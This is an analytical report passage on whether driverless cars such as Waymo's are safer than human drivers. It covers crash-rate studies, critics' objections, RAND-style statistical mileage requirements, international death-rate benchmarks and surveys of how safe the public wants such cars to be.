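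Waymo's involvement is a drawback, and the mileage is less than a tenth of the current total. Still, the claims study, the institute's study and Waymo's own comparison depend on different judgements, so a single mistake in accounting for police reporting, choosing benchmark streets or assigning fault would not easily produce a large reduction in all three.

### Zipper's objections

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, made the best-known case against such conclusions in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, published in January 2026, six months before the institute's study. He collected the doubts of several independent researchers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the evidence suggests they are "staggeringly safer". Some of the objections hold up better than others against the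 later data.

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The institute's study largely meets this objection because its researchers chose the human benchmark and decided which crashes to count themselves. They still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the written accounts of the crashes.

Liu also considered the comparison unfair because Waymo had driven mainly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways from the human data removes part of this problem. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or below, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the 68% this difference in roads explains. Area weighting should help, because slow streets tend to be in the same neighbourhoods,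 but it doesn't fully answer the objection.

Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that around half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 crashed cars had nobody inside. Crashes with an empty Waymo caused no injury in 81% of cases, compared with 55% for occupied ones. If every car had carried passengers and the injury rate had been that of the occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. Empty cars therefore account for only a small part of the reduction. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag were also less frequent, by 82%.

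Liu also suspected that robotaxi passengers would often leave their seat belts off, which would make crashes deadlier. At least one person was unbelted in five of the 33 occupied Waymos. This partly supports the concern, but Waymo had only three serious crashes in total, so a large effect is unlikely.

Software updates are a more persistent problem. Koopman argued that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because an old record may not describe the new software. Much of Waymo's record is recent, since it drove roughly a third of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, and the rates have stayed low as the fleet grew. But the school-bus violations followed an update to motion prediction, and an average over past miles can't rule out a worse fault in the next version.

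The lack of information about remote staff is still a problem. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, says that safety claims should state how much help humans give. Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, approved its programme. The crash rates include the effect of any help, so they are a fair measure of the cars and staff together. But they don't measure how safe the cars would be if they requested more help than the staff could give, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

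Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compared Waymo's fatal crashes with the national death rate. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 63.5 million, and was not directly responsible for either. American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death. Waymo's rate is higher, but the comparison again mismatches crashes and crashed vehicles. If three cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death against the miles of all three cars, while an operator with one car in the collision has the full death counted against its miles alone.

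The institute's data allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in the four areas were involved in fatal crashes on surface roads 4,895 times, or about once per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 127 million miles would be in 2.8 fatal crashes, and Waymo was in two. That is too few cases to show whether Waymo's rate is lower or higher than that of human drivers. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

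Such figures can depend heavily on a single crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025. A Tesla going 98 mph hit another car in the queue, killing one of that car's occupants, and the struck car then bumped the Waymo. This crash later made up a third of the statistical case in a New York report that Waymos are more dangerous than the city's professional drivers.

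Zipper's last major objection is that robotaxis could increase driving enough to cancel their safety gains. If they are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30%, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). He repeated the concern to Streetsblog NYC (2026) in April, adding that robotaxis might replace public transport. Waymo's crash reductions make his example look pessimistic. If every passenger mile also requires an empty mile, and Waymo has 18% of the human injury-crash rate, each passenger mile brings 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 times the injury crashes of a human-driven mile. The service would then still prevent injuries if more than 36% of its passenger miles replaced driving by people. If fewer did, because most passengers would otherwise have taken the train, it would add injuries. Crash records do not show how passengers would otherwise have travelled, so the objection remains open.

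### Other operators and the gaps in federal data

Almost all of this evidence concerns Waymo. The institute identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, 10 involving Amazon's Zoox and 10 involving others, but it could not calculate crash rates because it lacked their mileage. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* tried to compare Tesla's and Zoox's robotaxis with human drivers using the raw federal files, and concluded that little could be known except that Waymo was far ahead.

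The exception is an early comparison from San Francisco, where regulators had collected mileage data from companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) covered about a million driverless miles from Waymo's pilot service and about 750,000 from Cruise. Cruise's crash rate was higher. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

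Crash rates can differ greatly between Level 4 systems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on the Mcity track. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested, and its estimated crash rate was about one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of the average human driver. Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi, and a crash rate from tests is not directly comparable with one from public roads. Still, the result is a good reason not to generalize from Waymo's record to all Level 4 cars.

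Teoh and colleagues criticize the federal database, which NHTSA designed mainly to find defects. Companies often file several reports for one crash, and two companies may report the same one. Operators black out parts of their crash descriptions, sometimes the entire text, and terms such as "minor damage" can mean many things. The files don't distinguish remote workers who advise a car from those who steer it, and their injury scale doesn't match the one police use. Above all, companies don't have to report miles driven. The researchers had to read every description themselves, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to mark one main record per crash, adopt the police injury scale, and require monthly mileage for each location, reported separately for supervised and driverless cars.

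*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it can include every operator without needing mileage data. A language model classified descriptions of 2,450 incidents, 828 of them from years with matching national data. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, automated cars hit the other vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, whereas human-driven vehicles hit and are hit equally often.

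That pattern held even without the dominant operator, though the interval was then very wide. A fleet with a high crash rate could also show this pattern, because turning crashes would be a small share of its total if it had many crashes of other kinds.

Jang also found that the database is easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies. Towing can also be a misleading sign of severity, because companies collect cars that can't resume driving even if the damage is slight. Only the automated car needed a tow in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle did in 159.

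The operators' descriptions may also be biased. Damage records showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the text. This is a reason for caution about the institute's findings on who hit whom, since its researchers used the same kind of text. Jang based the rear-end result on the damage records instead and still found a large difference.

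### From these cities to other roads

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than the average human driver on surface streets in the five areas it serves. Uncertainty about roads, reporting and empty cars casts much more doubt on the size of the reduction than on whether there is one. When Waymo expanded to Austin and Atlanta, injury crashes were 84% below the benchmark in Austin and 87% below it in Atlanta, where the cars had driven fewer miles. These results are evidence that the safety benefit can carry over to similar American cities after preparation.

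Even so, Teoh and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to Waymo's future locations. Freeways are the most immediate example. Waymo's published comparison excludes them, so it can't show how the incidents that led California to ban Waymo's cars from freeways compare with human driving.

On roads outside the operational design domain, the same driving skill could produce a different overall crash reduction, because the mix of crashes would change. Waymo avoids nearly all junction crashes, which make up about 40% of the human benchmark, but only about half of front-to-rear crashes, which make up about 17%. In a hypothetical city where front-to-rear crashes were half of the total and junction crashes a tenth, the same reduction for each type would give an overall reduction of about 67%, down from 82%.

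That calculation is favorable to Waymo's cars, because the reduction in crashes at junctions may depend on how other people drive. A car that obeys every signal and yields correctly prevents the crashes it would otherwise have caused, but it prevents fewer of those that happen because someone else fails to yield. In the earlier worked example, such conflicts could be twenty times as frequent in looser traffic. Waymo's crash record cannot show how well its cars would handle them at that frequency.

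A human baseline for streets like the one in the Bangalore film would also require local crash records and an estimate of how far people drive there, separately for cars, scooters and rickshaws. If many injuries were never reported to the police, human drivers would look safer than they are, and the American correction of 32% could not be used to estimate by how much.

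## Statistics: how much driving is proof, and which average counts

Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries but not yet about deaths, which are so rare per mile that even a dangerous fleet can drive a long way without one. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive before its record counted as proof.

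### The RAND calculation

Suppose that a fleet has the same small chance *F* of a death in every mile it drives. The chance of *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If this chance is tiny, a death-free record of *n* miles is strong evidence that the fleet's true rate is lower than *F*. For a confidence level *C*, the required distance satisfies

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

and, since ln(1 − *F*) is practically −*F* when *F* is small,

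*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95% confidence, the distance is

*n* = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

The 95% means that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. It is not the probability that the cars are safer than people. A fleet safer than human drivers can still fail this test. One with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of passing, and one with a fifth of the human rate would have a 55% chance.

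A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. Kalra (2016) added in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 such cars would need six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be "the true test".

### When someone dies

A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will probably be in some fatal crashes, and each death raises the distance it needs. If *m* = *nF* is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, a fleet with two deaths reaches 95% confidence when

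e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.05

The left side is the chance that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two deaths or fewer. The solution is *m* = 6.30, which corresponds to 578 million miles. With one death the distance is 435 million miles, and with three it is 711 million.

Kalra and Paddock's best-known figures, in the billions, answer stricter questions.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
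|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precise estimate in the second row requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With the mileage in the third row, a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing. With 5 billion miles, its chance would be only 50%.

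These distances are so large because the difference to detect is so small. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion. But a fleet with an 80% lower death rate would have an 87% chance of passing the test by having no more than two deaths in 578 million miles. The RAND report therefore gives good reason to doubt claims to have proved a slight reduction in deaths, but it does not rule out proving a large one.

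Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. The 275 million figure doesn't apply to it, because that figure assumes no deaths and Waymo has been in at least two fatal crashes (and at most three, going by its count of serious crashes). The fairer human benchmark is the rate at which vehicles are in fatal crashes, about one per 45 million miles in Waymo's areas. To show a lower rate than that at the same level of confidence, Waymo would need about 283 million miles if it has been in two such crashes and 349 million if it has been in three. It was close by June but had not reached either distance. For injuries and crashes, it passed the distances in the table long ago.

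Fleets of this size were hard to imagine in 2016. In a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones called it "silly" to calculate how long 100 cars would take, since 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked whether a vehicle is safe enough to release, not whether a fleet already on the road has proved safe. Airliners have an excellent record, but regulators still have to decide whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, also defended the calculation, noting that aerospace researchers had reached similar conclusions almost 25 years before RAND.

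A large fleet accumulates evidence quickly, but it exposes more people to danger before anyone knows whether the cars are safe. If the cars were three times as deadly as human drivers, 275 million miles would result in about nine deaths instead of three. One compromise is to start with a small fleet and expand it a little after each period of safe driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this called confidence bootstrapping, which makes cautious predictions only for a limited period ahead and updates them as the miles accumulate.

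### What the developer knew beforehand

The RAND formula uses only the miles driven as evidence, but developers normally have other reasons for confidence before a car goes on the road. For example, they may have tested it in simulation or verified a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayes' theorem to combine this prior confidence with the miles driven.

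In their main example, an assessor begins with a probability *θ* that the car has met an ambitious goal, a death rate *G* that is 100 times lower than the human rate *F*. The method assumes the worst about everything that the assessor has not specified. If the car has missed its goal, the worst case is that it is only just more dangerous than human drivers, since that is the hardest danger to detect. The death-free distance needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

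*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*) / *θ*] / (*F* − *G*)

where the 19 comes from the odds of 19 to 1 that correspond to 95%. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. At even odds the formula gives 273 million, practically the same as RAND's answer.

Two assessors can therefore both reason correctly and still disagree about whether the same record is convincing. The case for the 69 million miles depends mostly on how well the developer can support the 90%, which is hard for software that learned to drive from examples.

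Strong prior confidence also makes a death more damaging to the safety case. After one death, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles if the assessor began 90% confident that the car met its safety goal. An assessor who began by treating all death rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. The method assumes the worst case, in which a car that met its goal would almost never have a fatal failure, so a death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal.

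### A new city or a new version

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that moves to a new city after driving 69 million death-free miles in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no more miles. With 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million death-free miles in the new city. With 80% certainty, it needs around 170 million, more than twice what the first city required.

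In this last case the assessor has more evidence than before but needs more miles, because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence about the first city and knows only that the second is probably no worse. More driving in the first city can't remove the 20% doubt about whether the two cities are alike. If the assessor is only 10% sure, or less, that the new city is no worse, the miles from the first city support no claim about it. An assessor considering a move from Phoenix to the Bangalore side street might well be in that position.

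Past miles lose much of their value as evidence when conditions change, even if conditions seem to improve. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that stays in one city as winter turns to summer. The share of difficult driving scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as only about 120 summer ones. The number is low because the method is cautious by design, and different starting assumptions would change it. Waymo's results in Austin and Atlanta suggest that more of the evidence carries over between similar cities.

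The same mathematics applies to each new version of the software, which supports Koopman's advice to restart the mileage count after a major update. Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If it replaced its software every month and restarted the count each time, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 20 per 100 million miles, 18 times the human rate in RAND's calculation.

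Discarding all earlier miles after an update would be excessive, because most updates change only part of a system. Injury crashes are also common enough to give an earlier warning than deaths. At its past rate, Waymo would have about ten injury crashes in 15 million miles, so a version several times as dangerous would probably stand out within a month. A fault that rarely caused injury crashes could go unnoticed for much longer, even if many of those crashes were fatal.

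Simulation can supply more miles than any fleet, but the simulated drivers must make dangerous mistakes about as often as real ones do. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded driving with a model's predictions from a moment earlier. Sometimes a vehicle's acceleration differed from the prediction by more than five standard deviations, and the usual bell curve underestimated how often this happened by a factor of about 70,000 on average. A curve with a much thicker tail came close to the recorded frequency and produced realistic crash rates in simulation. The recordings came from the United States, Europe and China, and the best-fitting curve varied considerably among them, so a simulation of Indian traffic would need Indian recordings.

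### The average driver in different countries

The human benchmark in the RAND calculation is uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that one year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, and that human driving changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved, but it has since risen. Raifman's more recent figure of one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million, would reduce the required 275 million miles to 240 million, so a driverless fleet would pass sooner without having become any safer.

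The differences between countries are much larger. Among countries with validated data for 2024, the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* gives rates from 1.6 deaths per 100,000 people in Norway to 15.4. India had 177,175 road deaths that year, or 12.6 per 100,000 people, according to the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Road Accidents in India 2024*. Zipper's *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric* (2026) reports an American rate of almost 12. By this measure, Indian and American roads look about equally dangerous.

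But deaths per person depend on how much people travel as well as on how dangerous each kilometre is. Comparing a driving system with human drivers requires deaths per distance, and many countries don't have reliable distance figures. The International Transport Forum had 2024 distance data for only 14 countries. Dividing its death counts by those distances gives 1.9 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres in Norway, 3.8 in Germany, 7.3 in South Korea and 9.8 in Hungary. A system that caused 5 would be about twice as safe as the average driver in Hungary but more than twice as dangerous as the average driver in Norway.

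The Indian ministry's long-run indicators adjust deaths for population and registered vehicles, but not for distance driven. In 2022 India had 168,491 road deaths and 354 million registered vehicles, or one death for every 2,100 vehicles. To match Raifman's American figure for deaths per kilometre, the average Indian vehicle would have had to travel about 61,000 km that year. Three-quarters of the vehicles are two-wheelers, so the real distance was surely much shorter and the death rate several times higher than the American one. If the average was 10,000 km, India had 48 deaths per billion kilometres, and if it was 5,000 km, it had 95. Nobody can say which of these benchmarks a driverless car in India would have to beat until somebody measures the distance properly.

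BITRE, an Australian government research bureau, finds that death rates per person, per vehicle and per distance are strongly correlated among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The choice of measure therefore matters less in those countries, but India shows that the same can't be assumed everywhere.

Even counts of pedestrian deaths can differ. The Indian ministry puts pedestrians at 20.6% of road deaths in 2024, or about 36,500 people. India's crime records bureau counted 25,769, or 14.7%, according to the Deccan Chronicle.

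### Who dies, and where

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). In India, riders of two-wheelers made up 46.2% of the deaths in 2024, while people in cars, taxis and vans made up 12.4%. Scroll.in reports that two-wheeler riders, cyclists and pedestrians accounted for 74% of deaths in India's large cities in 2023. Outlook India's *Youth Dying On The Roads* gives a WHO figure of up to 66% for pedestrians, cyclists and riders of two- and three-wheelers in South-East Asia in 2021.

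A self-driving car can help these people mainly by not hitting them. It does nothing for a rider who falls at a pothole or is hit by a lorry, unless the rider travels in the car instead. A national death rate therefore includes many deaths that better-driven cars could not have prevented.

Most road deaths in India happen outside the crowded city streets that its traffic is famous for. Cities with more than a million people had 16.8% of the country's recorded crashes in 2024 but only 9.7% of its deaths. National highways, which make up 2% of the road network, had 36.6% of deaths. Police attributed 70% of deaths to speeding, but only 4.7% to driving on the wrong side or poor lane discipline, and 0.3% to running red lights. These labels are weak evidence about causes, since each crash goes into a single category and police may choose speeding by default. Still, the figures fit the argument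 that slow traffic limits the harm from disorderly driving. The benchmark death rate for a slow side street in Bangalore could be much lower than the one for India as a whole.

### How a dangerous country changes the test

A high local death rate makes the standard easier to meet and increases the benefit of meeting it. A system that caused 5 deaths per billion kilometres everywhere would add about 3 deaths for every billion kilometres it took over from human drivers in Norway, but would prevent 45 in a country where human drivers cause 50. Showing with 95% confidence that the system is safer than human drivers would also take less driving in that country, 60 million death-free kilometres compared with about 1.6 billion in Norway.

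No real system would have the same death rate everywhere, because fast roads, poor lighting and reckless drivers endanger it too. If it were instead always 20% safer than local drivers, it would prevent 10 deaths per billion kilometres in the dangerous country and 0.4 in Norway. But in the dangerous country it would still cause 40 deaths per billion kilometres, about 21 times the Norwegian average. "Safer than local drivers" can therefore be a very low standard in the places where a system that meets it would save the most lives.

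### Whom to compare with

The human average also depends on which drivers within a country are counted. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Removing those crashes from the human rate gives a rough idea of how much higher the standard would be if it were based on sober or attentive drivers.

| Reference group | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles for 95% confidence |
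|---|---|---|
| All drivers, Hungary, 2024 | 1.58 | 189 million |
| All drivers, United States, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| The same, without crashes involving alcohol | 0.64 | 466 million |
| The same, also without distraction or fatigue | 0.51 | 591 million |
| All drivers, Germany, 2024 | 0.61 | 492 million |
| All drivers, Norway, 2024 | 0.31 | 976 million |

The two adjusted rows probably set the standard too high. They exclude deaths in crashes involving drunk, distracted or tired drivers but still include the miles those drivers drove, and the last of the three American rows counts some crashes twice. Alcohol may also have been involved in some crashes without causing them. Even so, a system that was 20% safer than the average American driver could be about a third more dangerous than a sober driver. Norway's rate is lower still, although it includes drunk drivers, so the roads and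 the country can matter as much as the driver's condition.

Local drivers are the fairest comparison for testing how a system handles particular roads, because they face the same junctions, weather and traffic. Koopman and Widen require a positive risk balance under comparable conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their cars look safer, such as an average that includes more dangerous roads, or to count only crashes that were mostly their own car's fault.

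Drivers of new cars are a better reference group for judging the software, since a robotaxi also has modern brakes and a modern body. Using this group made only a modest difference in the insurance study of Waymo. For judging the effect on public health, the right comparison is whatever the robotaxi replaces, which may be an old car or, in India, a scooter. American motorcyclists die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, according to Kalra and Paddock, so a scooter passenger who switches to a robotaxi may be much safer even if the software drives no better than the scooter's rider did. It would be a mistake to credit the software with that gain.

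Yoshida and Koopman question whether a merely average driver is the right baseline. Calculations can show how much the choice of baseline matters, but not which one is right. In these examples, changing the reference group raises the required distance from 189 million miles to 976 million for the same car.

### An average that hides a failure

Even with a well-chosen reference group, a comparison can mislead if it combines different kinds of road. Suppose 95% of a system's miles are on orderly roads, where human drivers cause 1 unit of harm per mile, and 5% are on disorderly roads, where they cause 3. The system causes a fifth as much harm as human drivers on the orderly roads but three times as much on the disorderly ones.

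| Roads | Share of miles | Human rate | System's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | 95% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Disorderly | 5% | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| All | 100% | 1.10 | 0.64 |

The totals are weighted averages:

human drivers: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10

system: 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 9 = 0.64

The system is 42% safer than human drivers overall but three times as dangerous as they are on disorderly roads, which account for 5% of its miles and 70% of the harm it causes. Even if it were six times as dangerous as human drivers on those roads, it would still roughly match them overall.

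The result also depends on the mix of roads. If disorderly roads made up 12% of the miles instead of 5%, this system would be no safer than human drivers. If they made up half the miles, it would cause 2.3 times as much harm as human drivers do. So even if a company reports its American record accurately, a city with a different mix of roads could be wrong to rely on it.

A comparison with human drivers can also distract from a better option. If the system drove only on the orderly roads and people drove on the rest, the total would be

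0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.34

which is 69% below the human total and barely half of what the system would cause by driving everywhere. Both arrangements are safer than human driving, so that standard alone gives no reason to prefer the better one. An operational design domain that excludes the disorderly roads would achieve it, although people on those roads would get none of the benefit.

Deaths would be a poor way to detect the problem. A fleet that drove 275 million miles would cover about 14 million of them on disorderly roads. If one unit of harm in the example is the American death rate of 2013, the expected number of deaths over that distance would be 0.4 with human drivers and 1.3 with the system, and there would be a 26% chance that the system had none. Injuries would make the problem easy to detect. By the same method, using RAND's figure for reported injuries, the system would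 hurt about 95 people on those roads, compared with 32 for human drivers. But the operator would have to report the injuries and miles on those roads separately.

Dividing the record too finely causes the opposite error. If an analyst runs independent tests on 20 road types, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one type will look dangerous when none is. A regulator can reduce this risk by naming the road types in advance and requiring enough miles on each.

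## Surveys of how safe people want driverless cars to be

A fleet can be safer than the average driver and still attract few passengers, or lose its permission to operate, if the public expects more. In surveys in several countries, most respondents wanted driverless cars to be much safer than the average driver, but how much safer depended heavily on the question asked.

### The risks people say they would accept

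Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether various risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, were acceptable. One group judged human-driven traffic and another judged self-driving traffic. Neither group was asked directly how much safer a driverless car should be. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, added 549 people in South Korea and compared the two countries.

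In both countries, the share of people who accepted a risk fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency *f*:

share who accept = *A* − *B* log *f*

where *A* and *B* are constants fitted to the answers. The line was lower for self-driving cars, so a self-driving car had to be safer to win the same acceptance. The table shows the risk that half of the respondents would accept.

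| Deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Real road deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Acceptable with human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable with self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The acceptable risk of death was 4.5 times lower for self-driving cars than for human-driven ones in South Korea, and 4.2 times lower in China. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, the ratios were 5.5 and 4.7. For injuries, they were 4.0 and 2.4. Liu, Wang and Vincent conclude that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet the respondents' demand on injuries, but its record is still too short to show whether it meets their demand on deaths.

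Half of the Chinese respondents would accept human driving only if it were about 90 times safer than it is, yet people in China use the roads every day. The limits people state are therefore a poor guide to the risks they tolerate when they need to travel. The ratio may be more reliable than the limits, because both groups had the same trouble judging tiny risks. But the interviewers recruited respondents in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so neither sample represents its country.

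In another experiment, 273 Korean students imagined a taxi that was exactly as safe as the average human driver. Their willingness to ride averaged 6.1 out of 10 if a person was driving and 4.6 if the taxi drove itself. Another 120 Koreans were told that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe. Their willingness averaged 5.6, which was not significantly below the score for the human driver. Liu, Wang and Vincent take this as support for their ratio. However, they tested nothing between equally safe and five times as safe, so a taxi that was twice as safe might have scored almost as high.

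### The belief that one drives better than average

In The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon writes that a car only slightly safer than the average driver would attract few buyers. He explains that most people think they drive much better than average, so they would not expect such a car to make them safer.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three American studies with 4,566 people in total. In the first, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly also wanted the car to be safer.

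Respondents to that survey could not say that they drove worse than average. The second survey asked people to rank themselves instead, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Half the sample put themselves in the top 24%, and they can't all be right if the sample is representative.

But most drivers can be safer than average when the average is a crash rate. Suppose that nine drivers have one crash each over some period and a tenth, who often drives drunk, has 11. The average is two crashes. A car 10% safer than average would have 1.8 crashes, 80% more than each of the nine drivers. If all ten switched to it, total crashes would fall from 20 to 18, but the nine would be worse off. They would have good reason to refuse the car, even if they judged their own driving accurately.

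The third study, from May 2018, tested whether overconfidence causes the demand for safer cars. Shariff and his colleagues told half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves. These participants ranked their own driving about 12 percentage points lower than the other half did, and they became willing to ride with less safe human drivers. The level of safety they wanted from self-driving cars hardly changed. Overconfidence may therefore explain less of the demand than the first two surveys suggest. Those surveys also used similar 100-point sliders for both questions, which could have made people's answers more alike.

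Participants still held machines to a higher standard. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it does at least as well as a person. The Chinese and Korean experiments suggest lower trust is part of the reason.

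Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, also asked American drivers what they would allow on public roads. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed their own driving was before they would ride in one, buy one or allow them on the road. That comparison makes sense for deciding whether to ride in or buy a car, but much less for deciding whether to allow them on the road. In the example above, the nine careful drivers should want the tenth to use the car, even if they would be foolish to use it themselves.

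### British surveys and workshops

The research company DG Cities surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom in December 2024. Its reference point was the "competent and careful" driver of British law, a higher standard than the average driver. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports how many respondents would use an automated vehicle at each level of safety.

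| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

So even cars as safe as a good driver were acceptable to little more than a third of people. But in other questions, small safety improvements gained wide support. In February 2025, the share of people who favoured introducing automated vehicles widely almost doubled if the vehicles would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10%. TransportXtra reports that a 5% reduction raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters.

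These answers are hard to compare with the American ones because they concern national casualties, not the safety of one car. Roughly,

national reduction = share of driving that is automated × reduction per mile

If automated vehicles did a tenth of all driving, they would have to be 50% safer per mile than human drivers to reduce national casualties by 5%. Supporting a policy on automated vehicles is also a smaller commitment than riding in one.

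Many respondents underestimated how dangerous the roads already are. When asked how many people were killed or seriously injured in 2023, 92% guessed too low. The average guess was 11,402, and the true figure was 29,711. Workshops can address this better than a short survey because people can learn the facts and ask questions before they answer.

The British government commissioned six such workshops, described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The researchers held separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers in the city of Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Eighty-four people took part. Before the workshops, 37.9% of respondents thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and 44.8% were unsure. Afterwards, 72.6% thought it reasonable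 and 16.7% were unsure.

Much of the increase in support seems to have come from participants learning what "careful and competent" meant. Many first took it to describe an ordinary driver, and most considered that standard too low. They became more supportive after seeing a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average. Some still found the words too vague, and a few wanted a standard closer to perfection. When the groups discussed imaginary road incidents, they nearly always decided that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident.

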